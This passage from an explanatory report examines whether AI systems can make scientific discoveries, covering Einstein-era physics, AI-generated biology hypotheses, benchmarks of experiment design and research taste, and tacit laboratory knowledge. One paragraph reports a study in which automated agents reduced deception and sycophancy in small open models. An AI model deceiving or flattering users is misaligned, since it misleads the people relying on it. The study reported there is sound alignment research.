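Zahavy makes a stronger claim, that language models are structurally incapable of abduction. He starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, and logic leads from the axioms to testable statements. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction. In his view, a modern language model might derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but it could not have come up with them.

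Zahavy's main argument is that Einstein had no error signal. Newton's theory agreed with almost every measurement, and astronomers blamed the oddity in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein instead began in 1907 by imagining that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, under which nobody can tell gravity from acceleration in a small enough region. Zahavy believes this insight depended on simulating a bodily experience.

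But there was an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein wanted to explain it. In December 1907, soon after he had thought of the falling observer, he told another friend, Conrad Habicht, that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would account for it. As far as we know, the anomaly did not lead him to the equivalence principle, but it did give him a target from early on and, as Zahavy himself relates, helped him choose between his own theories.

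Einstein also had a contradiction to resolve. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. If something suddenly pushed the Sun aside, the Earth would respond at once according to Newton's theory, but not for about eight minutes according to special relativity. Zahavy accepts that an AI could spot such a conflict, but says that finding an error differs from fixing it. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström also proposed a fix, publishing a theory in 1912 that fitted gravity into special relativity, but a later version predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slowly in the wrong direction. The contradiction prompted several theories, and observations helped to eliminate the wrong ones.

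A search for short theories would have had another reason to look beyond Newton's. In his theory, an object's resistance to being pushed and the pull of gravity on it depend on two separate kinds of mass, which happen to be equal. A theory with only one kind of mass doesn't need this coincidence. Zahavy replies that Einstein went through years of complicated and incorrect equations, so a machine searching for simplicity might have posited an extra planet instead. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only changes that bring an immediate improvement, but many searches look further ahead. Chess programs, for example, regularly sacrifice a piece for an advantage many moves later.

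Even if Zahavy were right about Einstein, one discovery can't show what every discovery requires. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports two replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. Farmer argues that people sometimes recognise, without any physical experience, that two separately developed ideas are the same, and the equivalence principle may be an example.

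In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in separate packets. This was one of the largest conceptual changes in physics, and it began with a prediction error and a fitted curve. That autumn, experimenters in Berlin had found that heat radiation at long wavelengths departed from the accepted formula. Planck quickly found a new formula that fitted, then spent about two months looking for assumptions from which he could derive it. Balani and Panda also use Planck as an example, but the record doesn't support their argument that he had no dataset to compress and was reacting to an absurd prediction of classical physics, that a hot object should give off infinite energy.

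Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested part of the jump directly. They gave 14 language models incomplete tables and asked for the missing part, under constraints that ruled out the most natural answer. In their simplest example, a hidden set connects two known items. One element would normally be enough, but the constraints require an operation that moves at least one element of the set, restores every element when applied twice, and leaves the element linked to the known items in place. The set may have at most three elements, so the only solution has three, with the linked element staying put and the other two swapping places.

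Three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, but found the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the models, only one of 13,300 constrained trials produced the natural answer. So language models can abandon a default and construct something that isn't in the data. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that Einstein's achievement also raises the question of how to find both.

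As a remedy, Zahavy proposes an AI with a world model it can act in, so that it could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. Such a system would learn to predict the results of its actions and choose which ones to try. If he is right, training on text is not enough for discovery, but discovery may still need nothing beyond prediction and planning.

### Hypotheses that laboratories confirmed

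Since 2025, AI systems have proposed several biological hypotheses that laboratory results supported. The best known came from Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents generate, debate and rank ideas. José Penadés and his colleagues asked it how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria. They travel inside protein shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

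According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system took two days to produce its top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs use tails from a variety of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can attach to, so using different tails lets cf-PICIs reach different species. The laboratory already knew the hypothesis was correct. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain that they had chosen a question they had already answered through years of experiments, but had not yet published the answer. The AI contributed a hypothesis, but not the question or the evidence. It also had a substantial clue, a 2023 paper from the same laboratory showing that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The new step was to suggest that the tails came from phages of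 different species.

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, did more of the research in a study of dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* reports that Robin searched the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and human researchers tested them on cells. Robin analysed the results and identified two promising drugs. One was ripasudil, which doctors already used for another eye disease but which, according to the paper, nobody had proposed for this one. Robin then suggested a follow-up experiment on how ripasudil worked and interpreted the data. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and Nature Asia (2026) notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical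 trials.

A machine can also run the tests itself, as Ross King's robot scientist Adam did in the 2000s. Adam proposed which yeast genes produced particular enzymes and checked its guesses with laboratory robots. Its programmers had set the form a hypothesis could take. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a successor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that uses language models as well as automated reasoning. The successor can identify questions about yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results.

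Other announcements have claimed more than has been confirmed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents found an unusual DNA pattern resembling the one behind CRISPR gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the system does. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) explains that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found repeats around an enzyme biologists already knew. One biologist objected that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

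Successes like those of Co-Scientist and Robin show that AI can propose useful hypotheses, but not how often it does. To compare an AI with a good biologist, we would need to know how many of the AI's other proposals failed. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) says that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI can generate far more hypotheses than scientists can reliably check.

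The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between exploring a set of concepts, combining them in new ways and transforming the set itself. Co-Scientist and Robin mainly combined existing ideas, which can be very productive. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers. No paper connected the two findings, so he suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. But neither the fish oil hypothesis nor the phage tail hypothesis required anyone to give up an existing concept, so these cases don't test the kind of jump Zahavy has in mind.

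### Good predictions from wrong concepts

Accurate predictions may give little reason to replace a concept, because wrong concepts can predict very well. In the second century, Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre and described each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre travelled round a larger one. His system gave useful forecasts of planetary positions for over a thousand years, and Copernicus's system of 1543 was not noticeably more accurate. With enough circles, an astronomer can reproduce almost any repeating path.

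Ptolemy's figures even contained Jupiter's distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's. He gave the planet a small circle with a radius of 11.5 units on a large one of 60, and 60 divided by 11.5 is 5.2, the same number as in the table above. This ratio had no special meaning in his system, but in Copernicus's system the small circle comes from the Earth's own motion around the Sun, so the ratio is Jupiter's distance from the Sun divided by ours. Someone who thought in Ptolemy's terms could forecast Jupiter's position but had no reason to look for Kepler's law.

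Two theories can also make identical predictions but lead to different discoveries. In the late 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it by sending light along two perpendicular paths, and found no significant difference in travel time. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion. At the Earth's speed, an 11-metre path would shrink by about 55 billionths of a metre, just enough to hide the expected difference.

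By 1904 Lorentz had equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's. They include

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t and x are the time and place of an event, v is the second observer's speed and c is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical aid. Einstein derived the same equation in 1905 from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers and that they all measure the same speed of light. For him, t′ was simply the time on the moving observer's clock.

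Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity made the same predictions for the experiments they both covered, so no scoring rule could have separated them on those results. But Lorentz had to assume that the forces holding matter together change with motion in the same way as electrical forces, and he would have needed another such assumption for any newly discovered force. Einstein's principles applied to any force, including gravity, and he soon used them to derive the equivalence of mass and energy. The mistaken concept of the ether made discovery harder but not impossible. Henri Poincaré, who never gave it up, worked out in 1905 that gravity should also travel at the speed of light.

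Wrong concepts do little harm when people use them only to forecast under familiar conditions. Sailors can still navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth. The harm comes when people use wrong concepts to decide what to change or where to look next. In London's cholera epidemic of 1849, the statistician William Farr found that death rates fell steadily with height above the Thames, which he explained by bad air gathering on low ground. His rule would have helped predict which districts would suffer most. But the authorities, who also blamed bad air, had been flushing the city's cesspools into the river, and many Londoners drank from it.

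Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have improved his forecasts without ever thinking of a microbe in the water, because nobody had recorded one. That is likely if the AI could only read the records. Farr could ask for new ones, and he began to collect figures on which company supplied each district's water. When cholera returned in 1866, he traced the worst outbreak to one company in east London.

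## How well AI systems choose experiments and research projects

John Snow chose to compare cholera deaths among the customers of two London water companies, which could show whether bad water or bad air spread the disease. Researchers now test whether AI systems can make similar choices. They usually give a language model a simulated world with hidden rules, let it buy data or run experiments, and compare its conclusions with the rules. Scores rose quickly during 2026, so it matters which models each test covered. It is harder to test how well AI systems choose whole research projects, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

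### Finding causes on a budget

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, published in November 2026, Liu and colleagues gave 13 language models sets of variables with random names and asked which ones directly affected an outcome. The models could make observations or run experiments, in which they set some of the variables themselves, until their budget ran out. Experiments used more of the budget than observations. The study covers 6,727 runs, 3,802 of them in systems where every effect was linear.

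The main difficulty is telling direct effects from indirect ones. If A raises B and B raises the outcome, raising A will also raise the outcome, even if A has no direct influence on it. To test for a direct effect, the agent has to change A while holding B and the other variables fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment. In one comparison of six models, four ran at most one controlled experiment per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic, ran none in 15 attempts, even when it could see the causal graph and only had to estimate the size of each effect.

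Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the first step that had failed. They attributed 94.4% of these errors in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear systems to experimental design. In these cases, the agent had never tested the variable in question, had tested it without holding the others fixed, or had used too few samples. They also gave Sonnet 4.6 accurate, ready-made experimental data on 15 systems. It identified the direct causes exactly in 14 of them when the data came from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments had let other variables change. Fifteen systems are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the model seems better at interpreting controlled comparisons than at recognizing when a comparison is misleading.

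In 80% of the linear runs that Liu and colleagues could check, the agents already had enough data to identify the causes. This is consistent with the 94.4% figure, which counts only evidence from experiments. These systems have no hidden causes, so an agent could also have found the answer in its observations by using regression, which in effect compares cases that differ in one variable but match on the others. Liu and colleagues ran this regression on the data the agents had bought. When that evidence is counted too, the share of errors due to missing evidence falls from 94.0% to 31.3% (the starting figure is 94.0% rather than 94.4% because some runs had no stored data). In 65.0% of the errors, the agent had the evidence but didn't draw the answer from it.

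The agents had two ways to make a fair comparison and often used neither. A short program that ran only the regression found the exact causes in 296 of 300 runs. Six language models with larger budgets found them in 16 of 48 runs on the same systems.

Multiplying the agent's budget by 125 raised its success rate in linear systems from 17% to 78%, but mainly because it tested more variables. It ran no controlled experiments at any budget below the largest. Limiting how much data the agent could buy at once raised its success rate from 21% to 64%, and also raised the share of runs with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%.

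The 94.4% figure mainly describes Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors in the study's breakdown by model. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran controlled experiments unprompted and, in one comparison, found the exact causes every time. Three weaker models ran none until Liu and colleagues gave them a written five-step procedure. With it, the models ran about three to five per attempt and succeeded 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. Two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted succeeded only 60% and 53% of the time, so knowing to hold the other variables fixed is not enough.

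### Discovering invented laws

Causal Discovery Bench supplies the list of possible causes. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open task, using 22 invented worlds in which particles move under unfamiliar forces. Some worlds contain invisible particles, and in one the force keeps reversing direction. An agent chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. After several rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' motion. The agent passes if the program's error is under 10% on a normalised scale and another language model, using a marking scheme written by experts, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

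Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra existed. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50% with five. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. They blame most failures on too little experimentation. For example, an agent that measures at too few moments can't detect that a force changes over time.

To measure how much the choice of experiments contributed, the researchers also ran a version in which the particles' starting conditions were random. The agent still saw the results and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the starting conditions themselves, and Opus 4.7 gained more from extra rounds. The open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests that their own choices were little better than random ones.

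GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction error but did not give the best explanations. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds, while its predictions continued to get better. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers, much as an astronomer could improve Ptolemy's forecasts by adding circles. They also cite an April 2026 study in which Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues examined the written reasoning of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of these records and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. These failures occurred even when the agents reached correct answers.

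*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separated what models already know from what they learn by experiment. The researchers took 20 classic scientific laws and relations from 23 papers published between April and September 2026, and made an altered version of each. In one condition, a model had to answer from prior knowledge alone. In another, it received observations that the researchers had chosen, usually four. In the third, it chose its own experiments one at a time and decided when to stop.

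Knowledge of familiar laws hindered the models when those laws were altered. With four preset observations, they found the exact formula for the classic laws 58.6% of the time on average, but never for the altered versions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, where they added new terms to published formulas and let 14 models query a simulator. All 14 recovered the textbook part of a law for how light fades as it passes through a liquid, but none found the added term. The best model, GPT-6, recovered the whole altered law in 42% of the 118 problems.

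In SciGame, choosing experiments helped the strongest model and harmed some weaker ones. On altered laws from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 7 of 72 runs (9.7%) with preset data and 12 of 72 (16.7%) when it chose its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 6 of 72 (8.3%) to 1 of 72 (1.4%). These counts are small, and the comparison favours self-chosen experiments because models choosing their own could run more than four.

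Even GPT-6 Astra did better with eight preset observations than with eight from its own experiments. By a looser standard that required only accurate predictions, it succeeded in 65.3% of runs with preset data and 30.6% with its own experiments. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since an agent still experimenting after eight observations counted as not having solved the problem. But the agents also started slowly, with almost no successes in the first two experiments.

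GPT-6 Astra did much better when Zhao and colleagues gave it the original and altered formulas and asked which was correct. In over 95% of runs, it needed only a single experiment of its own choosing. Choosing a test between two known hypotheses is therefore close to solved in these simple worlds. The difficulty is deciding where to look before there are any good hypotheses, and expected information gain doesn't help at that stage.

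### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration in small games that come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

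ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. A player who tried everything would use many more actions, so the model must have chosen fairly informative actions. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% also suggests that memory caused much of the remaining difficulty. Like Drexler's scientist who can't form long-term memories, the model experimented less well when it lost track of its earlier reasoning.

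The table lists the most recent models in each test. None of the tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models in early December 2026.

| Source | Date | Newest models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiemann and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 passed 26% of invented worlds in one attempt, 50% in five |
| ARC Prize | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on unfamiliar games, or 99.9% with its reasoning preserved |
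| Huang and colleagues | September 2026 | GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 recovered 42% of altered laws |
| Zhao and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra found the exact form of 17% of altered laws from recent papers |
| Liu and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra found the exact causes every time in one comparison |

### Choosing tests with a formula or with practice

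Some researchers avoid the problem by having the language model invent the hypotheses and an ordinary program choose the tests. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), the program looks for the experiment whose result the current hypotheses disagree about most. Suppose one hypothesis gives the speed of a reaction as 2C/(1 + C), where C is the concentration of a chemical, and another gives it as the square root of C. At a concentration of 2, the predictions are 1.33 and 1.41, which a noisy measurement might not distinguish. At 100, they are 1.98 and 10, so one measurement should be enough to tell which hypothesis fits better.

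Kabra and colleagues report that their system needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as its strongest competitors, although it used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Murphy's program, which approximates expected information gain in a similar way, needed even fewer experiments on 57 simulated enzyme reactions. It could adjust seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity, and run 22 experiments after an initial three. It also outperformed a language model that chose its own experiments and then made predictions directly from the data. That comparison doesn't isolate the choice of experiments, because Murphy's program also fitted explicit equations. Still, these systems show that a standard planning calculation can handle much of the task of choosing a test once a person or program has supplied good hypotheses.

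A model can also improve by practising. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles in a two-dimensional simulation, where the player places one ball and it falls under gravity. In the catapult puzzle, the ball must land on one arm so that the other throws a second ball at a target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved no cases of this puzzle without experiments, 11% when it could experiment but started afresh each time, and 83% when it also had notes distilled from earlier attempts.

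In one case the target was at position 3.50. Dropping the ball from a low point sent the other ball to 4.78, which was too far. Raising the drop point to weaken the throw sent that ball to −0.92, behind the catapult. According to the notes, small changes could cause sudden jumps like this, and the next drop should be midway between the two. The next throw landed at 3.29, close enough to succeed.

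The notes raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 6% to 100% on one of the two hardest puzzles and from 0% to 76% on the other. Nobody retrained either model. Experiments still mattered, however. When Sonnet 4.6 had the notes but couldn't experiment on the new case, its success rate on the two puzzles averaged only 19%, or 45% with more time to reason. With full feedback from the simulator, it averaged 91%.

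### Experiments that computers designed

Computers have already designed physics experiments. Mario Krenn's programs search for arrangements of optical equipment that produce a chosen quantum effect, and laboratories have built many of the resulting experiments. Krenn and Champion write that the programs have found set-ups that no human physicist could find, including ways to create complex entanglement, in which particles share a joint quantum state. The programs have also designed extremely sensitive gravitational-wave detectors.

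The researchers usually need weeks to understand why a design works. In 2021 Krenn's group introduced Theseus, a program that represents each set-up as a graph and removes every part that isn't needed. People can usually understand Theseus's designs at once and reuse the idea. After it found a way to produce one kind of entanglement between simple quantum systems, the researchers saw the underlying structure and extended it to more complicated systems.

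These successes depend on physicists knowing the laws of quantum optics well enough to calculate what an arrangement will do, which lets a program test huge numbers of designs without a laboratory. They also depend on a person stating a goal, so that the program can measure how close each design comes to it. Under these conditions, the search has gone beyond what experts could do by hand. But choosing an arrangement that will produce a known effect is a different task from choosing a test to find out which theory is true, and neither task settles which effects are worth producing.

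### Research taste

Scientists use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Some forecasts of AI progress treat it as a separate quantity. Even experts find it hard to define. In a project called SciMuse, Krenn's group asked more than 100 leaders of research groups in Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. The project now has over 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

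*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share the judgement of experienced AI safety researchers. The researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly confident in comparing. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time.

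Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. So Fable 5 may not have been much better than guessing, and it was clearly worse than the estimated human level. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. They scored close to 50%, with GPT-6.2 Astra below 50%. These results give no sign of improvement, though the test has too few pairs to prove that the newer models have worse taste.

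One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the model had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The labels also record what experts preferred, not which projects later succeeded, so a model with better taste than the experts would score lower whenever it disagreed with them.

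*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with papers published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature as it stood in 2025. The models identified the tasks and methods that a field would use, but rarely proposed the specific approaches it pursued.

This measure might also penalise a model for originality, but the proposals that matched no human paper were probably weaker ideas rather than opportunities that everyone had missed. When experts compared proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which, these proposals did worst. The experts rated the AI proposals as a whole furthest behind on expected success. They could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals.

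### How trial and error can replace taste

In August 2026, the same month as TASTE, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a much better result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

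The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in what an agent can check. In TASTE, an agent has to make a judgement before anyone has done the work. The agents at Anthropic had failures they could measure, so they could try a method, look at the score and try another. An agent with mediocre taste can succeed at this if tests take little time and compute.

Suppose 20% of an expert's ideas work but only 5% of a machine's do. An expert who can test five ideas has a 67% chance of finding one that works, while a machine that can test 50 has a 92% chance. If each could test only one idea, the expert would be four times as likely to succeed. Taste in choosing ideas therefore matters most when tests are slow or expensive. It also matters when nobody has defined a measure of success, whereas the agents at Anthropic started with failures that people already knew how to measure.

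More attempts help much less when a model has to judge the results itself. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, produce several formulas for the same scientific data and choose one. When the number of attempts rose from 5 to 20, the best available formulas improved by 4.5 points out of 100 on fit to new data and 5.3 points on scientific validity. The formulas the model chose improved by less than 2 points on each measure. In 60% of the sets of five formulas, another formula was at least as good as the model's choice on both measures and better on one.

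Stronger models are better at this kind of selection. Within a single attempt, GPT-5.4-mini submitted a formula that fitted the data worse than the best one it had tried, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was only 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A model choosing between formulas can measure how well each fits the data it already has, but no similar measure exists for research proposals.

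### A missing capacity or a lack of training

The evidence suggests that language models fail these tests of choosing experiments because they have not yet learned a skill they could learn, rather than because they lack some mental capacity that scientists have. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, and GPT-6 Astra, which reached the higher score, is still a language model. In the catapult puzzle, notes from a model's own experiments made a large difference without any change to the model. Written instructions also got weaker models to hold other variables fixed, though this didn't make all of them accurate.

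These gains fit the view that choosing an experiment is a form of planning. They don't show that better prediction alone gives a model this skill, since models that could already describe a controlled experiment often failed to run one. A system can be good at many kinds of planning and still need to learn how to choose experiments.

Existing tests of research taste can't show whether models lack a capacity for judging projects or have simply had little useful feedback on such judgements, because either would make them do badly on TASTE. In a simulated world, a model can find out within seconds whether its law was right, but a research project may take years to show its value, and even confident experts often disagree about proposals in advance. Baig and colleagues built TASTE because automating safety research will require models to do well at tasks like these, whose answers are hard to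 verify.

One way to find out how well AI systems can choose experiments and research projects would be to train a model on a large record of research choices and their results, then test it on later choices. Published papers could supply part of that record, as they do in IdeaTaste. But most failed projects never become papers, so the model would learn much more about what researchers chose to do than about which choices were mistakes.

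## Laboratory skill and engineering

Published papers also leave out much of the work that goes into an experiment. After choosing a test, somebody has to build the apparatus, get it working reliably, decide whether an odd reading is a real effect or an equipment fault, and repair whatever breaks. The simulated worlds in which researchers test language models skip these steps, because a simulator carries out the model's instructions exactly. A model could therefore do very well in simulation and still be unable to run experiments in a real laboratory.

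### Making an experiment work

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking complained in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that philosophers of science wrote almost entirely about theories, and argued that experiment "has a life of its own". Experimenters often find things they had no theoretical reason to look for. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel was using coloured filters to look at the Sun when he noticed that some let through more heat than others. He then held thermometers in the colours of a spectrum and found the strongest heating just beyond the red end, where he could see no light.

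Hacking also thought that experimenters spend most of their time getting an effect to appear reliably. Once it does, they have to show that the apparatus isn't producing it. His best example is the small dark dots that electron microscopes showed in blood platelets. Biologists put the platelets on a metal grid with labelled squares, looked at the same squares through a fluorescence microscope, which depends on quite different physics, and found the dots in the same places. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated instruments had produced the same false pattern.

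A supporter of the sufficiency claim can treat this as Bayesian updating. Suppose the biologists gave the dots a 50% chance of being real, and expected the patterns to match with 90% probability if the dots were real and 1% if they were not. A match would raise the chance that the dots were real to about 99%. Using a second instrument with different faults is a well-planned test, but the planner has to know what the faults are.

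Good predictions may show that something is wrong without showing where. In September 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Nearly every physicist expected a mistake, because the result contradicted special relativity. After months of checks, the team found that a fibre-optic cable was not fully screwed in, which had caused a timing error of about 73 nanoseconds. A clock running at slightly the wrong rate had offset about 15 nanoseconds of that error. Relativity gave the physicists a strong reason to look for a fault, but they had to test the equipment to find it.

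It is harder still to tell whether an experiment has worked when nobody knows what the right result would be. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and other laboratories built detectors that found none. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and pointed out that physicists could recognise a good detector only by whether it gave the right answer, which was what they disagreed about. He called this the experimenter's regress. Physicists usually escape it by feeding the detector a known signal, though they then have to assume that real waves would affect the detector in the same way.

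### Knowledge that people can't or don't write down

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that skilled people follow rules they don't know. A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. For a given lean, the radius of the curve must grow with the square of the speed. With a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 7 metres at 2.5 metres per second and 29 metres at 5 metres per second. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help a beginner. Polanyi later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and philosophers call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge.

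Factories also depend on this kind of skill. In Hungary, Polanyi saw a newly imported machine for blowing light bulbs go a whole year without making one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

In the early 1970s, Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. No team succeeded with written sources alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Some teams with such contacts still failed.

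One problem was the length of the wire between a capacitor and an electrode. If it was longer than about 20 centimetres, the current rose too slowly and the gas sparked instead of discharging evenly. Some builders had mounted their capacitors in an awkward position that happened to keep the wire short. At first they didn't know the length mattered, so they had no reason to write it down or mention it on the telephone. A visitor who copied the awkward layout got a working laser, but tidying it up could lengthen the wire and stop the laser from working.

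Collins later studied a measurement that took far longer to copy. Around 1980, physicists in Moscow reported that a sapphire crystal rang for an exceptionally long time after they set it vibrating. Western laboratories failed to match the result for almost 20 years, until a Glasgow team did so in 1999 after working with the Moscow group. The crystal hung from a fine thread, which needed a very thin film of grease. One of the Moscow physicists sometimes applied the grease by running the thread over the bridge of his nose.

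In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes three reasons why people don't put know-how into words. Sometimes they could explain it, but they keep it secret or don't realise anyone needs to hear it. The length of the laser wire is an example, since one sentence was enough to explain it once somebody had noticed the problem. Sometimes the know-how depends on the body, as with balancing a bicycle. Collins accepts that machines could acquire this kind, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. The third kind comes from living in a society, and he thinks only this kind is beyond any machine we know how to build. His example is cycling in traffic, where riders have to know what a driver's glance means in that city.

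If Collins is right, an AI could learn much of what the laser builders knew by asking better questions or by watching. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes a small example from medicine, in which an AI agent diagnosed rare diseases differently from a specialist. Its developers interviewed an expert, wrote down each step and gave the steps to the agent as instructions, after which it performed well. This works for steps that an expert can recall in an interview, but it wouldn't have worked for the laser wire.

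### What engineers know

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer at Stanford University, argued that engineering is more than applied science. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), he described several aviation cases in which engineers had to produce knowledge that scientists could not give them.

Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested about 150 model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford. Theory was not then accurate enough to design a propeller, so they systematically varied the shape and angle of the blades and recorded how each model performed. Designers could then look up a good propeller for a new aircraft. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation and argues that it lets engineers proceed without a usable theory. Durand and Lesley's tables were like a small version of David Deutsch's oracle, since they predicted results without explaining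 them, but they covered enough designs to be very useful.

Engineers also had to find out what they were aiming for. Early test pilots could tell which aircraft were pleasant to fly, but they couldn't say what a designer should change. It took about 25 years of flight tests to turn their opinions into numbers, such as how hard the pilot should have to pull on the stick for each extra g of acceleration. A planner can't optimise an aircraft for ease of flying until somebody has done this work.

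### The F-1 rocket engine

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V Moon rocket off the ground. Each burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second and produced enough thrust to lift about 690 tonnes. The liquids entered the combustion chamber through the injector, a metal plate about a metre across with thousands of holes. During development, combustion sometimes became unstable. The pressure could swing by more than its average several hundred times a second and wreck the engine. NASA lost an engine this way in a test on 28 June 1962.

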